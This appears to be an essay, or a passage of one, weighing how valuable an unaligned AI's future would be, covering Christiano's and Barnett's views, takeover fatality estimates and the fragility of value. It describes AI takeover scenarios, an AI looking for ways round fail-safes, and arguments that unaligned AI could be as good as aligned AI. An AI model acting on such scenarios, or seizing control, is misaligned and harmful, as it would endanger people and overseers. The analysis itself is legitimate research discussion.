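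Soares guesses that a random alien future is much better than an empty universe, but orders of magnitude less valuable than a future run by unenhanced humans. If alien settlement is worth 0.01 on the scale used here, preventing extinction gains 0.993 and the ratio falls to about 1.007. So Soares can agree that a worthless AI expansion is worse than a lifeless Earth and still think the difference is too small to affect priorities.

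Soares argues that this low opinion of alien futures isn't parochial, because concern for all sentient beings is itself a value that humans hold and another species might not. He imagines aliens about to wipe out a weaker species in their own part of space, a case where someone who cares about both species can't be indifferent to which values win.

Some of the settlers might be misaligned AIs rather than living species. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with such AIs. If those AIs settle space and produce nothing of value, the average settler is worth at most two-thirds as much as humans, which lowers the ratio from 3.3 to about 1.9. One commenter points out that we see no AIs settling space either, but this doesn't help us tell which kind of settler is more common.

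Another commenter thinks the argument could work even if aliens have quite different values. If agents across a very large universe reason alike, our decision to leave room for others is evidence that others will leave room for values like ours. This adds only modest support, because it relies on the disputed view that a choice can be rational partly because it is evidence of good outcomes it can't cause.

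### How common aliens are

Finnveden's estimate depends heavily on the self-indication assumption. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord draw no special conclusion from our existence. They account for how little anyone knows about the origin of life and find a large probability that there is little or no alien life, even on the optimistic estimates in the literature.

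A later model, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, shows how much the choice of principle matters. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. Under the self-indication assumption, the model makes it almost certain that many of them will appear in the region our actions can affect. Under a rival principle, by which people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, the model gives a probability of about 85% that none will.

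Even the 85% depends on whether planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support advanced life. If they can, most civilisations should appear long after ours, unless earlier ones take all the space first. Our early arrival would then be evidence for grabby aliens, as Soares argues, and the Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that in that case they probably do exist.

If there is an 85% chance that there are no aliens, and aliens would otherwise take 70% of the space, they take 10.5% on average and the ratio falls to about 1.1. Even that may be too high, because humans who are alone could settle all the space they can reach, instead of the 5% that Finnveden's simulation leaves them. About twenty times as much is therefore at stake in an empty universe, and counting the extra space brings the ratio to almost exactly 1.

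Finnveden argues that some people who reject the self-indication assumption should still act as if the universe is crowded. In a very large universe, many copies of our civilisation face the same choice, and there are more of them if civilisations are common. Some decision theories tell each copy to choose as if it were choosing for all of them. Finnveden's argument applies to people who accept such a theory and care about the total value produced everywhere. Others who reject the assumption have much less reason to use the factor of three.

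His estimate also assumes that travel between galaxies is possible. If it isn't, aliens are unlikely to reach our galaxy after a pandemic wipes out humanity, and an AI confined to our galaxy takes little from them.

### Who keeps contested space

The comment that derives the factor of three assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the space. If later arrivals could instead take half of the contested 70% from whoever holds it, and alien settlement is as good as ours, aliens would recover 0.35 from the AI. Preventing the AI's expansion would then gain 0.65, compared with 0.3 for preventing extinction, so the ratio would be about 2.2. If later arrivals could take the whole 70%, preventing either disaster would gain 0.3, and the AI would be no worse than extinction. But an AI that could seize space from its neighbours would push the ratio above 3.3, because it would destroy value outside the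 region humans would have settled.

A commenter who doubts the post's picture of AI argues that some AI catastrophes might leave space open to aliens, unlike the scenario familiar from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a single superintelligence kills everyone and expands into space. The commenter doesn't think arguments about AIs wanting resources can justify more than 90% confidence in any feature of the world after an AI catastrophe. If only half of AI catastrophes led to expansion and the rest left space open, preventing one would gain 0.65 on average, so the ratio would again be about 2.2.

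### A reason against gambling

The possibility of aliens also weakens one of the main arguments for building AI at bad odds. Binder's case for preferring any gamble to never building rests on valuing humanity's eventual extinction at zero. But if aliens would then settle 70% of the space as well as humans would, never building is worth at least 0.7, and the break-even probability rises from zero to 70%. If alien settlement is worth 0.01, as in the illustration of Soares's view, the break-even probability is only 0.7%.

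If alien settlement of space is worth much, AI developers also have a reason to add fail-safes meant to stop a misaligned AI from leaving the solar system, even if these could not save anyone on Earth. Such fail-safes would be hard to trust, since a superintelligence that wanted to expand would have a strong reason to look for a way around them.

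## Christiano and Barnett on whether an unaligned AI's future has value

Most of the calculations so far have put the value of an unaligned AI's future at or near zero. If such a future were worth more than one without advanced AI, the asymmetry would not hold. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano concluded that some unaligned AIs might do good things with the universe, though people shouldn't count on it. Matthew Barnett went further in 2024 and argued that utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer aligned AI.

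### Children and corporations

Christiano sees two ways in which AIs could spread through the universe, achieve their goals and make it better. They might be aligned and share our goals, or they might flourish on their own terms, with different goals that we would still be glad to see them achieve. He thinks alignment is by far the more likely route to a good outcome and treats the other as a plausible plan B.

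Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. They agree that it would be bad to leave the future to an AI that only maximizes paperclips, but they don't expect anyone to build one. Christiano suspects that they are thinking of AIs as children. He says it would be just as accurate to think of AIs as corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading across the galaxies in pursuit of some machine version of profit. He doesn't think either comparison settles the matter.

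Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern, for instance because it can suffer, from whether it wants things that are good. A being can deserve kind treatment without being fit to run the universe, but someone who cares about an AI's welfare may conclude that it should get whatever it wants. Christiano thinks the AI's preferences matter much more for the long-run future than its experiences do.

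This confusion could become dangerous once companies can design AIs to seem sympathetic. A PepsiCo-like AI might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. Christiano admits that people can also make the opposite mistake and treat creatures terribly when those creatures deserve sympathy.

### The simulated civilisation

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future controlled by a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. Few things would pass this test, but he thinks some unaligned AIs would.

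Christiano's first reason is the golden rule. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth harming the people of Alpha Centauri for their own benefit, much as he would be about one country doing this to another. If alignment is very hard, humans may be in a similar position towards unaligned AIs. Humans have all the power because they got here first, but by insisting on keeping it they might run a large risk of extinction or of building an AI that nobody would be happy with. A considerate civilisation might prefer to hand over control. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if AIs were drawn at random from the same range of civilisations as humanity. They almost certainly aren't, which he says makes the situation very confusing.

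He then imagines a way of building an AI that would come close:

1. Simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces an intelligent species with a civilisation.
2. Let that civilisation develop until it is slightly less mature than ours.
3. Show its people the real world and give them control of it.

The new rulers would run on computers and think perhaps a thousand times faster than us, so they would soon overtake us. Ecological disasters would hardly threaten them. Their alignment problem would also be easier, because they could think as fast as any AI they built.

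If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and get one inside somebody else's simulation. If a hundred civilisations all try to build aligned AI, each with a 10% risk of extinction, about ten of them die out, whereas none do if they all swap worlds. Christiano thinks the swap is much better for everyone.

A selfish civilisation could cheat by keeping its own planet and still receiving someone else's. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and releasing them only if they would make the same offer in our place. The testers wouldn't have to simulate the whole civilisation up to that point. He thinks someone could predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people at once. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take about ten times as many resources.

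One commenter doubted that the test would work. The simulated people would have to be generous and also test their own successors properly, and those successors would have to test theirs, because a civilisation that hands control to just anyone is no better than a random successor. Nobody can simulate this whole chain, so the testers would have to predict how an alien society behaves in a situation they can't reproduce, which might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano thought it looked easier, since anyone able to rerun evolution could try out the aliens under many conditions and even ask some of them for help.

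He also thinks the argument should appeal to people who don't care about deals with distant civilisations. We might be the ones inside the simulation, with someone outside testing our kindness. If so, we get out by being willing to release others. This works only if the testers can tell real kindness from a convincing act.

Christiano calls the whole plan "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical as a way to make AI. It may still show that an AI can be both unaligned and a good successor, but it is weak evidence about the AIs that companies are building, because companies don't make them by rerunning evolution.

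Christiano offers only a guess about unaligned AI in general. He thinks flourishing AIs might recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing at alignment, and he says more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If the loss would otherwise be total, *m* is 0.25, just below the 0.3 used in earlier examples for a future without advanced AI. The break-even probability then falls from 30% to about 7%. If good successors are worth 0.9 and all other unaligned AIs are worth nothing, *m* exceeds 0.3 when more than a third of unaligned AIs are good successors.

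Even if people knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI. With an aligned AI, people could keep thinking about what they want and hand over control later, whereas they can't expect to get control back once they have handed it over.

### Aligned under another name

A reader of the essay thought Christiano's argument was circular. In the reader's view, people would hand the universe to a simulated civilisation because they expected it to share some of their values, such as love or curiosity, and to act on them. An unaligned AI would then be valuable exactly when it was in fact aligned, whether or not anyone had designed it that way.

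Another reader pointed out that Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI bought the wrong fruit, but it is still aligned because it was trying to help. Under this definition, a simulated civilisation that pursued its own goals would be unaligned even if we loved the results.

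The first reader accepted this but replied that people should care about what the AI does. That seems right as a claim about what matters, but the narrow definition is more useful here because the broad one would make the asymmetry true by definition. A reader made the same complaint about Soares's ranking.

Another commenter said that even paperclip maximisers are not that bad, since humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. Christiano replied that if paperclips are halfway between extinction and flourishing, then getting paperclips is nearly as bad as extinction and avoiding it is nearly as important. In that case *m* would be 0.5, which is above 0.3, so the asymmetry would fail. Successful alignment would still be worth an extra 0.5, so people who reject the asymmetry can still have excellent reasons to work on alignment.

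### Barnett's utilitarian argument

Barnett doubts even that. Under total utilitarianism, an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, whether or not they are human or share human preferences. If unaligned AIs have preferences and satisfy them, a universe full of such AIs might be as good as one full of aligned AIs.

An unaligned AI's future might be worse if unaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious. Barnett thinks people assume they are less likely to be conscious because they picture a paperclip maximiser, and he points out that even a paperclip maximiser could enjoy making paperclips. Wanting a luxury watch doesn't seem to him much nobler than wanting paperclips, but getting one can still make a person happy.

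He also doubts that consciousness is rare. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both humans and octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, consciousness probably evolved more than once. Most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI could process information that way whether or not it was aligned.

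One commenter explained why this might not persuade people who expect disaster. These people often think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and of joy, curiosity and friendship as things that humans happen to value. Evolution may have produced consciousness several times in animals, but that doesn't show that consciousness comes with the ability to pursue goals, so the octopus is fairly weak evidence about AI.

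Barnett is also unconvinced by the argument that alignment matters because humans would use aligned AI to fill the universe with happy beings. Few people are total utilitarians, and birth rates are falling in much of the world. When people breed conscious creatures in large numbers, they do it mostly for food. People also like to leave wild places alone, whereas an unaligned AI might build datacentres there and run enormous numbers of conscious minds, an outcome a total utilitarian might have to prefer. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, so whether their AI workers are conscious would depend mainly on what is cheapest.

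Finally, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to learn a good deal from us. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even an AI with the wrong preferences would probably form them out of human concepts. He concludes that alignment work has very uncertain value for a total utilitarian and may be roughly neutral. In the comments, he put the chance that it does harm at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%.

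For alignment to do harm in this sense, *m* has to be above 1. If there is a 40% chance of that, *m* averages at least 0.4, even if the unaligned future is worth nothing the rest of the time. That is enough to lift it above 0.3. (It assumes that no unaligned future is worse than nothing, which some near misses would be.)

But Barnett mostly compares unaligned AI with aligned AI, not with a world that never builds advanced AI. His criticism of human values applies to both alternatives, since a future with aligned AI and a future without AI are both worth less than people hope if humans waste most of their resources by utilitarian standards.

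How AIs are treated could further lower the value of an aligned future. According to *The stakes of AI moral status*, AIs could quickly come to do most of our civilisation's thinking, so if they matter morally, they may matter more than anything else in it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Aligning such a system could itself mistreat it. If aligned AIs had bad lives, the difference in value between aligned and unaligned futures would shrink, but unaligned AI would compare no better with building no AI at all.

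### If the human species matters, or only people now alive

Barnett's conclusion changes if people value the survival of humanity for its own sake. Alignment is then clearly valuable, because almost all humans want to live and aligned AIs would therefore protect them. Delay is also clearly valuable if AI poses any real risk to the species. Someone with this view would accept a hundred-year wait for a cure for ageing, and billions of extra deaths, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects the view because it favours one species over others and rules out in advance that an AI civilisation could be equally valuable.

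Bostrom's 2003 calculation supports the same hundred-year wait on utilitarian grounds, and Barnett wrote partly to answer it. He says people who apply it to AI confuse the end of humanity with the end of everything valuable. An unaligned AI would probably leave an AI civilisation behind, whereas an asteroid would leave an empty universe.

This is a fair correction, and it is easy to include. If failure is worth *m* instead of nothing, one percentage point of extra safety gains 0.01 × (1 − *m*) of the future. In a future of a billion years, that is worth a delay of

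0.01 × (1 − *m*) × 1,000,000,000 years.

With *m* at 0.25, the answer falls from 10 million years to 7.5 million. With *m* at 0.99, it is still 100,000 years, provided that humanity is safe while it waits. So a modest value for the AI's future hardly affects Bostrom's argument. Barnett needs *m* to be extremely close to 1, or above it, and he argues that nobody can tell whether it is above or below 1.

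The third perspective counts only people alive now or in roughly the next century. On this view, alignment is even more clearly valuable, but delay has a serious downside. Barnett thinks AI could make people much richer and help them live much longer. Extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die, but nearly all of them will die of old age over the coming decades anyway. He suspects that delaying AI is harmful if the risk of extinction is below about one in three, a figure he takes from one version of an economic model by Chad Jones.

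Barnett argues that the dangers of AI are as speculative as the longer lives it might bring, because both depend on AI becoming very powerful. This is his reply to critics who might say that longer lives are too speculative to justify the risk. A commenter pointed out that a fairly limited AI, wired into the control of nuclear weapons, could kill billions without being able to cure anything. Such a disaster would probably fall short of extinction, though, so Barnett's argument may still hold for the very worst outcomes.

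### Who would make the good lives?

Several commenters thought Barnett was wrong about total utilitarianism. One argued for alignment on the same grounds as Christiano, that people could decide later to let other kinds of AI spread. Barnett answered that this keeps options open only for humans. He argued that the present generation will be replaced by either its children or AIs, and that preferring the children is not neutral.

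A commenter who works on AI safety disagreed with Barnett about where value will come from. The commenter expected most of it to come from beings who deliberately create good lives, and very little to be a by-product of ordinary economic activity. Suppose 1% of all computing goes to minds designed to have wonderful lives, and each unit of it produces a thousand times as much wellbeing as a unit spent on ordinary work. That 1% would then account for about 91% of total wellbeing.

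Most people wouldn't have to be generous. If a tenth of the world's wealth belonged to people who wanted to create good lives and the rest to people competing for status, the status-seekers might spend theirs on land on Earth or the prettiest stars. The others could then buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. The commenter also expects people to live far longer, become much more intelligent and think harder about what they value, so their present habits may be a poor guide to what they will do over millions of years.

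Barnett replied that happiness counts the same whatever the motive, so an AI that makes itself blissfully happy adds as much value as one that does this for somebody else. The commenter answered that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, and that ten billion rich humans could use only a tiny part of the available resources. Barnett thought this might count against alignment, because a small, rich human population could be worse than a vast population of poorer AIs.

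They also disagree about where moral reflection would lead. The commenter expects thoughtful humans to converge on broadly similar values, and expects AIs to end up with stranger ones because of how developers train them. Barnett doesn't see why reflection should lead people to the same values, and asks why, if it does, it wouldn't lead AIs to them too.

The commenter roughly estimated that a future controlled by other humans might be worth between a fifth and a twentieth as much as one guided by the commenter's own considered values, and a future controlled by unaligned AI between a twentieth and a hundredth as much. Dividing the AI figure by the human figure gives an *m* of 0.25 at the optimistic ends of the ranges and 0.2 at the pessimistic ends. Christiano, who also disagrees with Barnett, arrives at nearly the same value for *m*, although both numbers are guesses.

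Another commenter argued for alignment with a small model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and you hold one of them. Humans hold a thousand, including yours, and an aligned AI gives each equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has *S* sets of values picked at random from the million. Yours has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being among them and gets a weight of 1/*S* if it is, so its expected weight is 1/1,000,000, whatever *S* is. Judged by your values, aligned AI is a thousand times better, which would make *m* 0.001.

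Barnett objected that this argument would also apply to the next generation of humans, who will have different values too. Hardly anybody was a utilitarian five hundred or a thousand years ago. The commenter agreed that this kind of change in values is a worry, but expected to have much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

The model also assumes that humans arrived at utilitarianism by accident and that a new draw of values would probably not include it. Barnett thinks utilitarianism is a simple idea that many kinds of minds could reach, especially if they are conscious. The commenter thinks humans reach it partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs may lack. An animal has to learn and think with the same brain, and pain may be useful for that. In today's AI training, a separate process measures the AI's errors and then adjusts it, and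 the AI never perceives the measurement. The commenter gave about a 20% chance that some difference of this kind explains why animals feel pleasure and pain and AIs would not.

On empathy, Barnett said that explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, who are often described as sharing others' emotions less. The commenter replied that a pattern among humans is a poor guide to minds that may have no empathy at all.

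Part of the dispute was about which AIs they had in mind. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean AIs that don't share the preferences of their makers or users, just as employees don't fully share their employer's. He assumed that companies would still train them to be helpful and easy to work with. The commenter said this sounded more like fairly successful alignment. The AIs that matter for the asymmetry are the ones that seize power. They are unlikely to be typical of the helpful AIs Barnett described, so even if an average unaligned AI would have decent values, the ones that take over may not.

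### How many people would survive a takeover

A takeover also affects the people who are alive when it happens. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that a takeover would kill about half of them on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. It describes itself as low-effort and its topic as very speculative. It counts people as dead if an AI digitises their minds against their will, or changes them so much that they are effectively someone else.

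The notes consider three causes of death.

| Cause | Effect on living people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% die on average | 15% |
| AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. If the causes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is about 22%, close to the 25% in the notes. In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die. The expected death toll is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51% of people.

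The industrial expansion of an AI with total power and no interest in people would kill everyone by default. The AI might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. But Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, though possibly in shelters on a ruined planet.

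An AI might care that much for two reasons. It might have picked up a little concern for humans in training, or someone else might reward it for keeping humans alive, such as aliens it meets later. The notes also include acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each can predict that the other will do the same. Humans in some other part of reality, where alignment went well, might make such a trade on our behalf.

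The notes give an 85% chance that the AI has at least slight motivation and, if it does, a 20% chance that this isn't enough. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. It might not be enough if the AI is too impatient to accept even a short delay, if several AIs are racing each other for resources, or if the AI never acts on such a minor goal. Strong motivation, which the notes give a 30% chance, would improve people's chances a little further.

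### Would slight concern buy anything?

One critic called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a universe with humans to one without them, all else being equal, and still prefer the galaxy to the humans.

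The notes' author replied that slight caring meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He said that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. This answers the charge of fallacy, but it makes the 85% harder to believe, because it now has to be the chance that an AI has a kind of concern that survives however much the AI stands to gain. The critic thought that some humans have such concern but saw little reason to expect it from an AI trained by trial and error.

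A reader of the notes put the chance that an unaligned AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10% to 15%, nearly all of it from dealings with aliens. If that chance is 12.5% and the rest of the notes' reasoning is unchanged, the chance that industrial expansion kills most people rises from about 25% to nearly 90%. The estimate of 50% deaths therefore depends almost entirely on the probability that the AI cares, which nobody knows how to measure.

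An AI with weak feelings about people might also act on those feelings in odd ways. The critic suggested that it could kill everyone while trying to make the Earth more beautiful or law-abiding by some crude measure. Soares, replying to the notes, likewise expected any weak preferences about humans to be distorted. He emphasised that both sides agree on the larger point that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and, at best, leave humanity as something like zoo animals.

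Deaths during the takeover itself are no easier to predict. A weak AI might start a nuclear war or release a virus because it couldn't win otherwise. The notes' author found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill few people, and thought that an AI could often gain power slowly without provoking anyone. But coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

For someone who counts all future people, these estimates hardly change *m*. If value depends on resources, survivors who get a billionth of the universe add about a billionth to *m*. The estimates matter far more on the person-affecting view. If half of the people alive now survive and live about as well as they would have without AI, a takeover is worth half as much to people alive now as not building AI, so *m* is half of *b*. With *b* at 0.3, *m* is 0.15 and the break-even probability is about 18%. If half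 survive, *m* exceeds *b* only if the survivors' lives are more than twice as good as they would have been without AI. An AI that spared people and cured ageing might achieve that, but people kept like zoo animals probably wouldn't live that well.

### How high *m* would have to be

The next table uses the impersonal view. The third column gives the break-even probability if the alternative is never building advanced AI, with *b* at 0.3. The last column uses the earlier example of a 30-year wait, with a 97% chance of survival and then a 95% chance of alignment.

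| Assumption about unaligned AI | *m* | Compared with never building | Compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its future is worthless | 0 | 30% | 92% |
| It spares people but gives them a billionth of the universe | about 0 | 30% | 92% |
| Its values are a random draw from a million | 0.001 | 30% | 92% |
| The safety researcher's pessimistic figures | 0.2 | 12.5% | 91% |
| Christiano's guess | 0.25 | 7% | 91% |
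| A 40% chance that it is at least as good as aligned AI | 0.4 | build at any odds | 90% |
| It is just good enough to be a good successor | 0.9 | build at any odds | 65% |

When the alternative is never building advanced AI, *m* doesn't have to be very high to overturn the asymmetry. If a future without advanced AI is worth only 0.02, even Christiano's guess is more than high enough.

Waiting sets a much higher bar, because a delayed launch is also worth more if unaligned AI turns out to be good. In the example, waiting is worth 0.97 × (0.95 + 0.05*m*), so building an unaligned AI now is better only if *m* is above about 0.97. An AI that only just met Christiano's standard for a good successor would be below that threshold.

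## Partial success at alignment, from near misses to delayed failure

Christiano and Barnett both allowed for unaligned AIs whose values overlap with ours. There are several arguments against assuming that more overlap means a better future, and that half-successful alignment is therefore worth about half as much as success. According to these arguments, an AI with almost the right values could be as bad as one with completely alien values, or much worse, and a safety method that works for only a few years could do more harm than having none.

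### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that inherits human values reliably and in detail. He thinks losing a single value can be enough to remove almost all of the future's worth. An AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. An AI that cared about everything except consciousness might build a busy civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

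Carlsmith examines this claim in *An even deeper atheism*. He passes on an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that these are rather special kinds of small error. But Yudkowsky seems to have subtler ones in mind too. If somebody had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, Yudkowsky would expect the value of the resulting future to fall quickly as they altered it.

The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a general argument is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. The extremal version runs roughly as follows:

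1. Two slightly different sets of values agree about most ordinary choices.
2. A very powerful AI searches far beyond ordinary choices.
3. Out there the agreement breaks down, so the option that the AI likes best is, by our values, no better than one picked at random.
4. A random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to us.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that the argument isn't specific to AI. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most things today, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure could each ruin the universe by the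 other's standards. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even themselves after reading a book that changes their mind.

Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimisation, and an AI's values might differ from ours in one of those ways. But people have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which an AI lacks, so his argument is only a reason to doubt that every small error is fatal.

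The outcome also depends on how hard the AI pursues its goals. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith considers an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. Its behaviour might not differ much from what its makers intended unless it took those ideas to extremes, whereas a paperclip maximiser makes very little that people want even if it pursues its goal only weakly.

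### A model of the small error

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the worry. In its model, researchers want an AI to share the human value function *f*, which scores every possible state of the world, but the AI ends up with its own function *g*. The researchers can't ensure that *g* equals *f*, but they can ensure that it passes some test of similarity to *f*, and then they deploy the AI.

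The AI then shifts the world towards states that it scores highly. In one version of this, the Boltzmann optimiser, the probability of a state *x* is proportional to

*p*(*x*)e<sup>*kg*(*x*)</sup>,

where *p*(*x*) is its probability before the AI acts and *k* is the AI's power. At *k* = 0 nothing changes. As *k* grows, nearly all the probability moves to the AI's favourite states. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if the expected human score falls to its minimum as *k* grows without limit, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

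Their simplest example is an AI that controls two railway switches. People give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 to making one train turn, 0.4 to making the other turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. Suppose the AI agrees about the first three but gives the crash a 1. It is wrong about only one of the four states, but if it is powerful enough, it will crash the trains.

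The same is true in any finite world where people consider no state perfect and don't rate all states equally. A catastrophic AI can then pass the test unless the test demands an exact match. People are better protected when they consider more states perfect. If they give a perfect score to 100 states out of 1,000, a catastrophic AI has to be wrong about all 100 and at least one other state, because otherwise it might choose a state that people consider perfect.

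A larger toy example shows why weak AIs may give no warning. It has 1,000 equally likely states. People score 500 of them at 0.9, 499 at 0.1 and one at 0. The AI gives every state the same score as people do, except that last state, which it scores at 1.

| Power (*k*) | Chance of the worst state | Average human score | Score with the right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
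| 50 | 23% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.90 |

At a power of 10, the AI looks almost perfectly aligned, and making it more powerful has so far helped, but the small error in its alignment ruins everything at a power of 100.

Cross and colleagues suggest developing AIs that don't maximise, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the top share of their options. In this example, a quantiliser choosing among the AI's 100 top-ranked states would pick the worst one 1% of the time and average 0.89, losing almost no value while avoiding the collapse.

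The problem is worse in a continuous world, where the state depends on quantities that vary smoothly, like the positions of atoms. A catastrophic AI can then pass any test that tolerates even a tiny rate of error. The proof adds a spike at the lowest point of the human value function, and the spike is so thin that a random check will almost certainly miss it.

In their last version, the AI values everything that people value and always prefers more of each, but it trades these things off differently. A restaurant AI that cares about meals served and customer satisfaction might spend its budget on the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. Cross and colleagues prove that for any outcome in which nothing valuable can increase without something else valuable decreasing, some AI of this kind will aim for it. The danger therefore depends on how bad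 the worst of those outcomes is.

A near miss need not be very bad. Suppose people value amounts *a* and *b* of two goods at 2*a* + *b*, while the AI values them at *a* + 2*b*. If *a* and *b* can add up to at most 1, people would do best with only *a*, which they value at 2, but the AI produces only *b*, which they value at 1, so half the value is lost. If the limit is instead *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1, a mixture can give a larger total than either good alone, and the AI's choice keeps 80% of the value.

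The theorems prove that a catastrophic AI could pass the test, but not how likely such an AI is. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked example as unnatural, and they expect the most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability would require knowing how often training produces each value function. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

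However, the railway AI is worse than useless, because an AI that set the switches at random would crash the trains only a quarter of the time.

### Near misses

Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an AI with nearly human values could cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. People care about creatures that can feel, so such an AI is more likely to fill the universe with them and to get something about them wrong.

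His extreme case is an AI that contains a perfect description of human values and has instructions to maximise them. A cosmic ray or a programmer's slip then changes a plus to a minus, and the AI minimises human values across every galaxy it can reach. A more accurate description of those values makes the result worse. Soares gave the worst futures almost no chance because they would require something that actively works against human values, but a flipped sign could produce such a thing by accident.

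Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and several teams could write the goal independently and compare results. But people do make this sort of mistake. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email that appeared to be from Google. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate" and advised changing the password immediately. Hackers got into the account, whereas a reply in gibberish would have done no harm.

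In a milder and perhaps more likely case, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible. Its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind here than after a sign flip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

He therefore expects the risk of a near miss to follow a hump-shaped curve as alignment research increases. If nobody does any, AIs end up with goals unrelated to human values and the risk is close to zero. Perfect alignment research also brings the risk to zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and more research makes a near miss more likely until that point. Nobody knows where on the curve the world is now.

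The curve leaves out other kinds of suffering, and Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An indifferent AI might simulate people or animals in agony because the results are useful for some calculation, and nothing in its goals would make it stop. A near-miss AI might at least have learned to avoid torture. It might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it creates few minds that can feel anything.

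Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is about as probable as extinction and comparably serious, and that superintelligence could either cause it or help prevent it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) adds that futures without humans may contain vastly different amounts of suffering, and names space colonisation by a misaligned AI as one possible source. If an indifferent AI causes enough suffering as a by-product, *m* is below zero even without a near miss.

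Tomasik would rather see more work on avoiding near misses than a change in the total amount of alignment research. He mentions a principle called "separation from hyperexistential risk", meaning the risk of an outcome worse than extinction. Yudkowsky proposed that designers should keep an AI so far from such outcomes that no single error could produce one. For instance, an AI built for a limited task may not need a full description of what people love and hate, and without one, a sign error in its goals can't turn it into an expert torturer. But such an AI also can't pursue everything people value, so people would miss some of the benefits expected from full alignment.

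### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

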